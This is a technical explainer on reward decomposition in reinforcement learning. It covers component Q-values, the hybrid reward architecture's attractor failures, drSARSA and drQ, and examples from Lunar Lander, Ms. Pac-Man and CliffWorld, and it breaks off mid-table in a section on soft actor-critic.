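# Reward functions built as sums of named components in control tasks

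## Rewards written as a sum of named components

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to control something, such as a simulated spacecraft, a walking robot or a game character. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training changes its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Designers of control tasks usually write the reward as a sum of several terms, each meant to encourage or discourage one aspect of the behaviour, and give each term a name such as "progress", "fuel" or "crash". Many systems keep only the total. Others also keep the individual terms and train a neural network to predict each one, so that a person can see how much reward the network predicts the agent will gain from progress and how much it will lose by crashing.

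The total reward is the single number that training maximises. A reward component is one term of the sum, a function that turns a state and an action into a number. A component label is the term's human-readable name. The learning algorithm does not use the label, so renaming "crash" to "term 4" does not change the behaviour the agent learns.

### States, policies and values

The usual model of a control task is a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state s, which for a spacecraft might consist of its position, speed and tilt. The agent takes an action a, such as firing an engine, and receives the reward R(s,a). The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent chooses its actions using a policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s.

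Because an action can have consequences much later, the agent maximises the discounted return, R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …, on average over everything that chance might bring. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes a reward count for less the later it comes. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its face value. The action value, or Q-value, is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on:

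Q^π(s,a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ,aₜ) ], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a.

Now let the reward be a weighted sum of m components, R(s,a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Rᵢ(s,a). The weights wᵢ are plain numbers. Each Rᵢ can be as complicated a function of the state as the designer likes, since only the adding-up has to be linear. Every component then has a value of its own, the component value Qᵢ^π(s,a), which is the expected discounted sum of that component's future rewards under π. These values add up in the same way as the rewards do, as MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove in a few lines:

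```
Q^π(s,a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ,aₜ) ]
         = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢ Rᵢ(sₜ,aₜ) ]
         = E[ Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ,aₜ) ]
         = Σᵢ wᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ,aₜ) ]
         = Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ^π(s,a)
```

The third line swaps the order of two sums, which is valid when there are finitely many components, the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. The fourth uses the linearity of expectation, which means that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the quantities depend on one another, as fuel use and crashing may well do.

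The proof takes every expectation over the futures that a single policy π produces. The theorem holds for any fixed policy, but it fails if different components use different policies.

### Monster-Treasure

*RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy task in which an agent shares a small grid with a treasure and a wandering monster. Six numbers describe the state: the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the agent, the monster and the treasure. Reaching the treasure gives +2 and touching the monster gives −2. The reward is R = R_treasure + R_monster, with both weights equal to 1, so the agent receives 0 if both happen at once.

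Suppose γ = 0.9, the episode ends at the treasure, and only two routes lead there. The short route takes three steps, with a one-in-four chance of touching the monster on the second. The long route takes five steps and is safe.

| Route | Treasure value | Monster value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.9² × 2 = 1.62 | 0.9 × ¼ × (−2) = −0.45 | 1.17 |
| Long | 0.9⁴ × 2 = 1.31 | 0 | 1.31 |

The theorem holds in each row, and an agent trained on the total takes the long route. But an agent trained only on the treasure component would take the short route, for a treasure value of 1.62, and one trained only on the monster component could avoid the monster, for a monster value of 0. These values sum to 1.62, which is more than the total for either route. In general, when the weights are non-negative, the weighted sum of the best values achievable for each component separately is at least as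 large as the best achievable total, and usually larger.

A component's value can be defined in two ways. Its own-policy value is the expected return from that component if the agent pursues it alone from now on. Its shared-policy value is the expected return from that component under the policy the agent follows for the total reward. Only shared-policy values are certain to add up to the value of the agent's policy. The hybrid reward architecture, an influential early design, learns own-policy values instead.

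The weights need similar care. Because they are separate from the component values, anyone can recalculate the value of an existing policy under new weights without retraining. If the monster's weight is cut to a tenth, the long route is still worth 1.31, but the short route is now worth about 1.58, so an agent retrained on the new weights would switch to it. MacGlashan and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, because component values describe only the policy the agent has learned and don't show what it would do after further training.

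### Lunar Lander

Lunar Lander's reward function is a convenient real example because many researchers have used the task and its code is public. The agent steers a small spacecraft down to a landing pad. The *Lunar Lander* page in the documentation of Gymnasium, a standard library of test tasks, lists eight entries in the state: two coordinates, two velocities, the tilt angle, the rate of rotation, and whether each of the two legs is touching the ground. In the basic version, the agent can fire the main engine, fire the left or right side engine, or do nothing. MacGlashan and colleagues divide the reward into nine components, and the source file *lunar_lander.py* gives the amounts.

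| Component label | Occasion | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| landing | the craft comes to rest | +100, on the last step |
| crash | the body hits the ground, or the craft leaves the screen | −100, on the last step |
| main | the main engine fires | −0.30 per step at full power |
| side | a side engine fires | −0.03 per step at full power |
| position | the distance to the pad changes | +100 per unit closer |
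| velocity | the speed changes | +100 per unit slower |
| angle | the tilt changes | +100 per radian straighter |
| left leg, right leg | a leg gains or loses contact | +10 or −10 |

The position, velocity, angle and leg components are shaping rewards, which give the agent reward for partial progress so that it can start learning before its first successful landing. They reward only changes in the craft's state, so a craft that hovers motionless earns nothing from them, and a leg that stays on the ground earns its 10 points once.

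For example, a craft directly above the pad might fire its main engine for one step, during which its height falls from 0.500 to 0.495 in the task's units, its speed from 0.22 to 0.21 and its tilt from 0.05 to 0.04. Position contributes +0.5 to the reward, velocity +1.0, angle +1.0 and main −0.3. An ordinary learning agent receives only the total, 2.2.

Even here, the names are somewhat imprecise. "Crash" also covers flying off the side of the screen, and the lander gets the full "landing" bonus even if it comes to rest away from the pad. On the last step, the code replaces the reward with −100 or +100 instead of adding that amount to the other components. Anyone who splits the reward therefore has to set the other components to zero on that step, or the parts will not sum to the total.

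The reward can also be split into fewer than nine parts. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) uses eight, with one component for both legs. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version of the task for research on multiple objectives, has four: one for crashing or landing, one for all the shaping, and one for each kind of fuel. Unlike the nine-part version, the four-part version does not distinguish between states where neither crashing nor landing is near and states where the two are equally likely, because its "crash or land" value is close to zero in both cases.

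### Where the components come from

In Lunar Lander, the designer specifies the reward components in code, as do users of current robot-learning software. In *mjlab* (2026), a simulation framework, users register reward terms one by one and a "reward manager" computes their weighted sum. *Isaac Lab* (2025), whose design *mjlab* follows, can log how much each term contributed. *HORIZON* (2026) trains a legged robot on fourteen such terms, including one for keeping to the commanded speed, with a weight of 1.25, and one for joint acceleration, with a weight of −0.00000025. The weights alone are a poor measure of importance, because the speed term can never exceed 1 before weighting, while the acceleration term is a squared quantity with no upper limit.

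Language models now write some of this code. The prompts in *ROOT* (2026) require a function that returns the total and a dictionary of components. For one simulator, they require six to twelve components, several of which are compulsory. *CoRe* (2026) instructs its model to make the components sum to the total. *HARBOR* (2026) checks the arithmetic at every step, but it accepts a product of terms as well as a sum. The theorem above does not cover products, because the average of a product is not in general the product of the averages. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model divides existing reward code into parts and invents a concise name for each.

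Components such as "safe" or "smooth" may have no formula, but people can supply a label or a judgement for each one, for example by watching two recordings of a robot and saying which was smoother. Separate judgements matter most when they conflict. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of driving, where one option may be faster and the other safer. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead of a human judge to compare recordings of four-legged robots separately for velocity tracking, stability and smoothness. A single network learns a score for each criterion at its own output, or head, on top of layers that all three heads share, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The meaning of each component depends on the question put to the judge. The question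 about smoothness includes an instruction to prefer a robot that does not stumble even if its movements are slightly less smooth, so the "smoothness" head also has to learn about stumbling.

Sometimes only the total is visible, and an algorithm has to infer the components. Lin and colleagues posed Monster-Treasure this way, giving the learner only the sum and requiring it to find two functions that add up to it. A reward of 0 is then ambiguous, because it arises both when nothing happens and when the agent reaches the treasure and the monster in the same step. Such algorithms also receive no names for the components, so a person has to examine what each output responds to and then choose a label.

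### What people want the names for

One use of named components is debugging. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk over obstacles, and early in training it tended to stand still. The component values showed a reason that a low total return would not reveal. The agent predicted almost no reward from "forward", while the penalty for falling, "failure", dominated its choices. The researchers started the weight on "failure" at 0.01 and raised it gradually towards 1, and the robots made more progress early in training.

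Language models that tune controllers also seem to benefit from seeing the separate reward components. *Privacy-Preserving Prompted Policy Search for Robotic Control* (2026) reports that feedback including the components raised the average return in nine of ten environments, with an increase from 122.57 to 151.46 in a highway-driving task. Some of the other gains were tiny, and the feedback also contained further diagnostics, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the components. It is still plausible, as the paper suggests, that the components help by distinguishing policies that earn similar totals through quite different behaviour.

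Explanation is the most researched use of decomposed rewards. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that when a racing agent swerves, its overall Q-value does not show whether it was heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle. On Lunar Lander, they expected the crash penalty to govern decisions close to the ground and were surprised to find that the shaping rewards for velocity and distance did. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) found that lay participants who saw a bar for each component value understood the agent significantly better than those who did not (p = 0.012). *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) likewise found that component values helped people judge what an agent preferred, in a driving task and in Pacman. These experiments measure how well people interpret the component values,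 not whether those values are correct.

Oversight requires more than either. MacGlashan and colleagues hope that developers will catch problematic behaviour before they deploy an agent, but warn in the same passage that value estimates are the agent's beliefs and may be wrong. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that looking at the type of reward an agent is seeking is enough to understand why it chose an action. This is true only if three questions have good answers.

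- **Are the parts unique?** Lin and colleagues note that one could also split the Monster-Treasure reward into two identical halves. The halves add up just as well as "treasure" and "monster" do, and neither deserves either name.
- **Do the parts stay separate?** Heads that share layers can pick up each other's information, so that a "fuel" head comes to respond to an approaching crash. The term for this is leakage.
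- **Do the names stay true?** A label is faithful if its head responds to what the label names, in the right direction and amount, and does not respond to what the other labels name. A designer can check the code for "crash" by reading it, but a trained network's "crash" output needs a test.

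## The hybrid reward architecture, which trains each component for itself

The hybrid reward architecture (HRA) gives each reward component its own head and trains that head as if its component were the only reward. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) introduced the design in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* to make agents learn faster, and did not present it as a way to explain the agents' behavior. Its heads still correspond to nameable things, such as a particular fruit or ghost. The design can fail in a well-understood way because it adds up the heads' values, even though each value is calculated as if the agent will follow that head's own policy.

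### One update per head

HRA builds on Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, Q-learning moves its estimate of Q(s,a) towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The estimate therefore assumes the best available action at every later step. A deep Q-network, or DQN, does this with a neural network. HRA repeats the procedure for each component:

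1. The network reads the state s, and each head k outputs a value Q_k(s,a) for every action.
2. The agent adds up the heads, Q_HRA(s,a) = Σ_k Q_k(s,a), and takes the action with the largest sum.
3. The environment returns the next state s′ and a separate reward R_k for each component.
4. Training moves each head towards its own target, R_k + γ max Q_k(s′,a′), by reducing the sum of the heads' squared errors.

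Each head computes the maximum in the last step separately. One head's target may therefore be based on the agent going left next and another's on it going right, while the agent may do neither. All the heads can still learn from the same experience because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn the value of one way of acting from data gathered by another. If training succeeds, each head learns its component's own-policy value.

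### Why the heads are easier to learn

Suppose an agent has to collect fruit on a 10×10 grid as quickly as possible. Five of the ten possible fruit locations hold a fruit at the start. The value of the whole task depends on the agent's position and on which fruits are left, which together have about 64,000 combinations. The dependence is complicated because the agent needs a good route through all the remaining fruits. The own-policy value of a single fruit depends only on its distance from the agent. If the agent can reach the fruit in d steps, the value is γ^(d−1).

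However, these simple values do not add up to the value of the whole task. Van Seijen and colleagues call a training target "consistent" if an agent that always picks the highest-valued action behaves optimally for the total reward, and "semi-consistent" if such an agent behaves well but not optimally. In general, HRA's target is at best semi-consistent. They accept this because the agent only needs the values to rank its actions sensibly, and very different sets of values can produce the same ranking.

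They also tried a second target, which replaces the maximum with an average over all the actions:

R_k + γ Σ Q_k(s′,a′) / |A|, where |A| is the number of actions.

Each head now estimates what its component would yield if the agent chose all its later actions at random. Because all heads evaluate the same policy, their values add up exactly to the random policy's value for the total reward, by the theorem in the previous section. The agent still picks the action with the highest sum, so it does not behave randomly. This works surprisingly well in navigation tasks, probably because a random walker is more likely to reach a prize when it is close, so the values rise as the agent approaches one.

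Van Seijen and colleagues compared HRA with DQN on the fruit task, using the same network for both: 110 binary inputs, a hidden layer of 250 units, ten heads with four action values each, and a fixed layer that sums the heads. The only difference was that training compared the sum with a single target in DQN, and each head with its own target in HRA. HRA did clearly better, and it did best with the random-policy target. When each head received only the agent's position and its own fruit as input, HRA improved further but DQN got worse. DQN probably got worse because it was still being trained to estimate the value of the best route, which the ten heads cannot express when each has information about only one fruit. The comparison is not entirely even, since HRA received ten separate reward signals and DQN only their total.

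Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) provide further evidence in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by four of HRA's authors. They trained networks directly on the correct values for 1,000 states of a smaller fruit grid, which removed the difficulties of exploration. If learned perfectly, own-policy values would give worse behaviour than optimal values. With only 1,000 examples, however, the own-policy values were easier to learn, even when a single output predicted their sum. Separate outputs sped up training further. Much of HRA's advantage seems to come from the simpler target, and only part from the separate heads.

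### Horde

HRA descends from *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011), a system for learning many predictions at once on a robot. Each prediction is made by a small learner called a demon, which predicts the answer to one question about the future. Four things define the question: a policy, a reward to add up, a rule for when to stop, and a final reward on stopping. For example, a demon can predict how many more moves a game will last by using a reward of 1 per move and a final reward of 0. The answer is called a general value function (GVF) because its reward need not be the one the agent is trying to maximise.

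Some Horde demons evaluate a fixed policy, as HRA's random-policy heads do, and others learn the best policy for their own reward, as HRA's standard heads do. Sutton and colleagues judge a prediction by how closely it matches the return its stated policy would produce, so two predictions of the same reward can differ and both be right if one is for the component's own policy and the other is for a shared policy. This difference doesn't matter in Horde, where each prediction is for a separate question, but it does in HRA, which adds the predictions together.

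### Ms. Pac-Man

The best-known test of HRA was the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids four ghosts. A pellet is worth 10 points and a power pellet 50. Power pellets briefly turn the ghosts blue, and each blue ghost the player eats is worth 200 to 1,600 points. Fruits are worth 100 to 5,000. Van Seijen and colleagues added a 1,000-point penalty for touching a normal ghost and gave every object in the game its own component.

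The implementation also had a good deal of knowledge about the game built in. Its code extracted the objects' positions from the screen, and the agent learned a separate general value function (GVF) for each location it discovered in the four mazes, nearly 1,800 in all. Each GVF gives a number between 0 and 1 for how readily Ms. Pac-Man would reach that location by moving at random. It depends only on her position and heading, which have about a thousand combinations, whereas the full game has around 10⁷⁷ states. The GVFs were therefore small enough to store as tables, without a neural network.

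To value an object, the agent looked up the GVF for the object's current location and multiplied it by a fixed number: 10 for a pellet, 200 for a fruit, 1,000 for a blue ghost and −1,000 for a normal one. This calculation assumed that ghosts stood still and Ms. Pac-Man moved at random, so the "ghost" value was not a forecast of the points that would be lost to ghosts. The multiplier for fruit was the same for a cherry worth 100 points as for a banana worth 5,000.

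Simply adding the values raised the score to about 10,000, but it then began to fall because the agent had trouble finishing levels. When only a few pellets remained, the ghost values outweighed the pellet values. With these multipliers, a ghost cancels out a pellet even if the ghost's GVF is only a hundredth as large as the pellet's. More training made the problem worse, as the agent learned to avoid ghosts from further away. The random-policy target probably contributed, since it includes the risk of running into a ghost by moving at random, which an agent that chooses its moves can mostly avoid.

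The researchers solved the problem by rescaling the combined value of all the point-scoring heads to lie between 0 and 1, and by reducing the ghost multiplier to −10. The last few pellets then counted as much as a full maze of pellets had. But the agent no longer chose actions by the plain sum of its component values, because each pellet's influence now depended on what else was on the screen.

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
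|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier agent | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with object positions | 2,423 | 589 |

The fixed-start test always begins the game the same way, and the random-start test begins it from a random point in a human's game. A3C, a standard learning method of the time, did poorly even with the objects' positions as input, so HRA's preprocessing of the screen cannot explain its lead. But A3C lacked both the separate rewards and the table for each location, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

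Microsoft, which owned the researchers' lab, announced that their divide-and-conquer method had reached the maximum score of 999,990. That run used an extra head, which recorded any sequence of actions that completed a level without losing a life and forced the agent to repeat it the next time it played that level. This works because the game is deterministic, and van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that it exploits a weakness of the fixed-start test.

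Other agents have since passed HRA's ordinary scores without a reward for each object. MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, scored 243,401 in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) and still heads the archived leaderboard in Papers With Code 2's *Atari Games on Atari 2600 Ms. Pacman*. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists 57,403 for Agent57 after 90 billion frames. Dreamer, a general-purpose agent, roughly equals HRA with 24,079 after 200 million steps in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). The same paper puts the human record at 290,090. The usual standard for "human-level" play has also changed. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses a human reference score of 6,951.6, less than half the figure in the HRA paper. Test conditions differ between these papers, so small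 differences in score mean little.

### Two prizes and an agent that waits

HRA's standard update can fail completely in a task with a single decision. Suppose an agent can take prize A, take prize B or wait. Each prize is worth 10, taking either one ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. HRA has one head for each prize.

| Action | Head A | Head B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Take B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
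| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Head A values waiting at 9 because an agent rewarded only for prize A would take it on the next step, for 0.9 × 10. Head B gives 9 for the same reason. The sum is 18, but the agent can never have both prizes. Waiting leaves the agent in the same state, so it waits forever and earns nothing.

Each head gives the correct own-policy value of its component, so training the heads for longer would not change the numbers. But a person who read the 9 as "the reward this agent expects from prize A" would be wrong, because the agent will get 0.

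Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. The cause is the same as in Monster-Treasure, in that HRA adds up the maxima when it should take the maximum of the sum:

Σ_k max Q_k(s′,a′) ≥ max Σ_k Q_k(s′,a′).

With prizes r₁ and r₂, waiting is worth γ(r₁ + r₂), so the agent waits whenever this exceeds the larger prize. If the prizes are equal, the agent waits at any γ above 0.5. If one prize is worth 10 and the other 1, waiting at γ = 0.9 is worth 9.9, slightly less than 10, so the agent takes the larger prize.

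The situation resembles Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves because it cannot choose between equally attractive options. A coin flip would save the donkey, but Laroche and colleagues point out that randomness does not help the agent, which strictly prefers waiting to either prize.

Attractors can also arise when collecting one reward leaves the others available. In another of their examples, the agent stands against a wall with three fruits around it, each two steps away. Moving towards one fruit takes it further from the other two. At γ = 0.9, that move is worth 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³ = 2.36, while bumping into the wall is worth 3 × 0.9² = 2.43. So the agent bumps into the wall indefinitely, although it could collect all three fruits one after another.

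### Cures

Laroche and colleagues prove that a task has no attractors if, for every component, no action is ever worse than wasting one turn. This condition can hold in scheduling, where working on one job only delays the others. It fails in most navigation tasks, since moving towards one goal can take the agent further from another.

A lower discount factor also helps, because it makes waiting less attractive. In a deterministic task where the agent can undo every move and no reward is negative, γ ≤ 1/(|A| − 1) guarantees that there are no attractors. With four possible moves, the bound is 1/3. A reward that the agent collects on its fifth step then counts for only 1/81 of its value, so distant rewards have little effect on what the agent does.

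The random-policy target removes attractors. In the two-prize task, an agent that picks among the three actions at random has an expected return of 4.76 from each prize, so each head values waiting at 0.9 × 4.76 = 4.29. The sum, 8.57, is less than the value of taking a prize, so the agent takes one. However, this target makes the agent too cautious. A random walker would probably fall off a narrow bridge, so an agent that relies on the random walker's values avoids bridges it could cross safely.

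The remaining option is to train every head on the policy the agent follows for the total reward. This corrects HRA's failure in CliffWorld, a small grid task, but the heads no longer learn the values of their own policies. Laroche and colleagues prove that this training leads to the optimal policy if every head sees the full state. The proof does not cover heads that see only part of the state, which were a large part of HRA's appeal.

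The researchers compared the options in Pac-Boy, a simplified maze game with up to 75 fruits and two randomly moving ghosts. A fruit gives +1 and touching a ghost gives −10. When each component learned values for its own policy with γ = 0.9, the agent went straight to the centre of the maze and stayed there, moving only when a ghost came close. It scored barely better than a simple linear learner. Lowering γ to 0.4 made the same method nearly optimal, but it performed badly when the researchers added noise to the rewards. The agent that used random-policy values avoided fruits near ghosts and rarely finished the maze. Training the components on the policy of the agent as a whole was nearly optimal at γ = 0.9, and it handled noise with a hundred times the variance better than the low-γ version did.

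Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, trace the discovery of this basic flaw to a 2003 paper by Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars, who showed with a counterexample that separate Q-learning for each component can produce a non-optimal policy. The HRA paper cites that work and says that HRA deliberately relaxes the optimality requirement to learn faster.

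### What "HRA" means in robot learning

Recent robotics papers often apply the name HRA to networks that do not learn own-policy values, or cite HRA as the model for such networks. This is partly because a robot's joints can move by any amount, so there is no short list of actions over which to take a maximum. Many robot-learning methods instead train one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their value. Splitting the critic into heads gives one value per component, all for the actor's single policy.

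Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, train a two-legged robot on six reward components, including step length, motor torque and falling. They object that HRA updates each head with a different policy and so ignores the influence of the other components. They instead update every head using the actor's next action. They also weight the components differently at different stages of training, so that the robot can, for example, learn to balance before it learns to walk forward.

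In a later system from the same lead author, a language model chooses the weights (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning*). The model writes a set of weighting rules before training, then picks one every 100 rounds based on the robot's performance on each component. It also writes an extra reward component. Across six simulated robots, the system scored 6.48% higher on average than PPO, a standard training method that uses only the total. The reported scores imply an average gain of about 4.3% without the extra component, so that component accounted for roughly a third of the improvement. For one four-legged robot, it accounted for almost the entire gain. Because the weights change during training, the robot does not maximise one fixed total throughout.

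In *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train robot arms to pick up and move objects. Their critic, which they call "HRA", has a "task" head and a "grasp" head, and both estimate returns under the policy that the robot follows. The "grasp" label is slightly loose, because that head's reward includes a penalty for switching the gripper between open and closed. Compared with an earlier method, success rates rose from 60% to 80% with a tennis ball and from 60% to 90% with a banana. But the researchers also changed how the arm and the gripper learn together, so the split critic may account for only part of the improvement.

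## Training all components on the policy the agent follows

HRA's failures disappear if every head learns a shared-policy value instead of an own-policy value. This takes only a small change to the algorithm, which is to use the same next action in every head's training target, even when that action is bad for some components.

### Q-decomposition

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent built from several subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. Each subagent sends its Q-value for every possible action to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the largest sum. Q-values are more useful to the arbitrator than recommended actions, because an action that is second best for every subagent may be the best overall.

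Q-learning subagents would have HRA's flaw, but if each subagent uses a method called Sarsa, the agent reaches an optimal policy. The name stands for "state, action, reward, state, action". Sarsa moves its estimate of Q(s,a) towards r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes in the next state. Because a′ is the same for every component, the targets add up:

Σ_k [R_k + γQ_k(s′,a′)] = R + γQ(s′,a′)

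The right-hand side is the target of an ordinary Sarsa agent that receives only the total reward. If the agent stores its values in a table, splitting the reward therefore produces a value for each component without changing the agent's behaviour.

Juozapaitis and colleagues call this method drSARSA. An agent has to explore while it learns, usually by choosing a random action with some small probability ε. These random actions are among the a′ in the targets, so the heads learn the values of the exploring policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that this is a drawback, because people normally switch exploration off after training and the agent then follows a different policy.

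Suppose an agent walks along the edge of a cliff, where one of its four moves would take it over the edge and lose it 10 points, and it picks a random move with probability ε = 0.1. It steps off with probability 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025 at each step, so each step along the edge lowers the "cliff" value by about 0.25. Without exploration the agent never falls, and the correct "cliff" value is 0. Reducing ε during training only partly solves this, because explaining why an agent preferred one action to another requires accurate values for both, and the agent has to try the worse action often enough to learn its value.

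### Decomposed Q-learning

Juozapaitis and colleagues' alternative is decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ. It first finds the action with the largest sum of component values in the next state, then updates every head towards its own value for that action. The three methods differ only in the action they use in the target:

```
HRA       R_k + γ Q_k(s′, a_k)    a_k: the action with the largest Q_k(s′, ·)
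drSARSA   R_k + γ Q_k(s′, a′)     a′:  the action the agent takes next
drQ       R_k + γ Q_k(s′, a⁺)     a⁺:  the action with the largest Σ_j Q_j(s′, ·)
```

drQ's component targets sum to R + γ max Q(s′,·), the ordinary Q-learning target for the total reward. Like Q-learning, drQ is off-policy, so the heads learn the values of the greedy policy however much the agent explores.

The update itself was not new. Jelle Kok and Nikos Vlassis had used it in 2004 for teams of cooperating agents, and it is also the "empathic" training that Laroche and colleagues recommended as a cure for attractors. Juozapaitis and colleagues added a proof that each component value converges, and not only the total. Their theorem covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, and values stored in a table:

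Suppose the agent updates every state–action pair infinitely often, with learning rates α_t that satisfy Σα_t = ∞ and Σα_t² < ∞. Then, with probability 1, Q_k(s,a) converges to Q_k^π*(s,a) for every component k, state s and action a, where π* is the optimal policy for the total reward.

The first condition on the learning rates keeps learning from stalling too early, and the second makes random errors average out.

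The standard convergence proof for Q-learning is enough for the total. It relies on each round of updates shrinking the largest error by a factor of γ on average. This argument does not carry over directly to a single component, because a⁺ depends on all the other components and can switch as their estimates change. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the component errors start to shrink in this way after a finite number of updates. Intuitively, once the total values are accurate enough to rank the best action first in every state, a⁺ stops changing and each head evaluates one fixed policy.

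The theorem does not cover neural networks. For larger tasks, the researchers use the same target in a deep Q-network and call the result drDQN, but its accuracy has to be checked by experiment.

### When two policies tie

The intuition behind the proof assumes that each state has a single best action, but in the two-prize task from the previous section, taking A or B is equally good. Unlike HRA, a drQ agent takes a prize, because waiting is now worth only 9 in total. But the split of that 9 between the heads depends on what the agent would do after waiting.

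| What the agent does after waiting | Head A | Head B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes A | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| takes B | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| flips a coin | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

All three policies are optimal, and each row is correct for its own policy. The total reward determines the sum of the component values but not how that sum is divided among them. If the prizes vary randomly around an average of 10, the higher estimate can keep switching between A and B during training. The component values for waiting then rise and fall repeatedly while their sum hardly changes. A rule for breaking exact ties would not prevent this, since noisy estimates are almost never exactly equal.

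Near-ties cause a similar problem even when the theorem applies. If prize A is worth 10 and prize B is worth 10.01, the only optimal policy is to take B, so the expected reward from A is 0. Lowering B by 0.02 makes A the better prize, and the expected reward from A jumps to 10. Two training runs with almost identical total values can therefore have very different expected rewards from each component.

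In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) present a method that learns the joint probability distribution of the components' returns instead of an average for each. They prove that the whole distribution converges to the correct one for a fixed policy. When the agent also improves its policy by choosing the action with the highest expected total return, they guarantee convergence only for that expected total.

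The joint distribution contains information that the averages lack. An agent that flips a coin between the two prizes expects 5 from each, but only the joint distribution shows that it always gets exactly one. Zhang and colleagues tested their method in a maze where reaching one reward rules out the other, and its predictions closely matched the true distribution. On six Atari games, the method did at least as well as HRA, but it did not consistently beat a method that learns only the distribution of the total.

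### CliffWorld

CliffWorld is small enough that the correct component values can be calculated exactly. The agent moves around a grid with four reward components: "cliff" (−10), "gold" (+10), "monster" (a penalty) and "treasure" (+1 for the upper chest and +15 for the lower one). Reaching a cliff, a monster or a treasure ends the episode, but reaching gold does not. The best route goes around and along a row of cliffs to the lower chest.

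Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents with HRA, drDQN and the neural version of drSARSA. Each component had a simple linear network that received the agent's position. At intervals during training, the researchers used the known rules of the grid to calculate the exact component values of the policy the agent would follow without exploration, and compared them with the networks' outputs. The average error fell almost to zero for drDQN and drSARSA, which both learned the optimal policy, but stayed large for HRA, which did not learn it. The bias from exploration evidently did little harm to drSARSA here, although ε never fell below 0.1.

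HRA failed in the cell directly below a treasure chest, where the correct move is up. The agent instead moved right into the wall and stayed in that cell until the episode ran out. Its "treasure" values were similar to those of the other agents, but its "gold" head predicted extra reward for each of the three moves that do not end the episode, because an agent that pursued only gold could still walk back to the cliffs and collect some. The HRA agent never does this. At γ = 0.99, delaying even the 15-point treasure by one step reduces its discounted value by only 0.15 points, so a small overestimate of future gold is enough to keep the agent at the wall.

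Results were similar in Lunar Lander. The drDQN and drSARSA agents learned to land safely, while HRA's policy kept getting worse. Its craft flew off the screen or toppled over, which ended the episode early and avoided further penalties for fuel, speed and tilt.

### Continuous control

drQ takes a maximum over all the actions, so it does not suit tasks with continuous actions. For these, MacGlashan and colleagues adapt methods that train an actor and a critic. Every head of the critic evaluates the actor's next action, so the heads learn shared-policy values. Their template has three steps:

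1. Give the critic one output for each reward component.
2. Train each output with the method's usual update, using that component's reward in place of the total.
3. Before improving the actor, add up the weighted outputs to recover the total value.

The researchers applied the template to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method, and called the result SAC-D. The plain template performed worse than SAC in many settings, and they needed two further changes to match SAC's performance.

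SAC adds a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the actor's choices, so that the policy does not become too predictable before it has explored enough. SAC-D treats this bonus as an extra component with its own head, so the designer's components add up to the value that the actor maximises only if the entropy component is included. The reward for this component is −γα log π(a′|s′), where α sets the size of the bonus, although the published formula omits the minus sign.

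The first change concerns a safeguard against overestimation. The actor looks for actions that the critic rates highly, so it tends to find and exploit the critic's errors. SAC therefore trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates. Applying this rule to each head separately turns out to be a mistake. Suppose the two critics give these values for the same action:

| | Progress | Crash | Total |
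|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Critic 2 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Lower value of each component | 4 | −3 | 1 |

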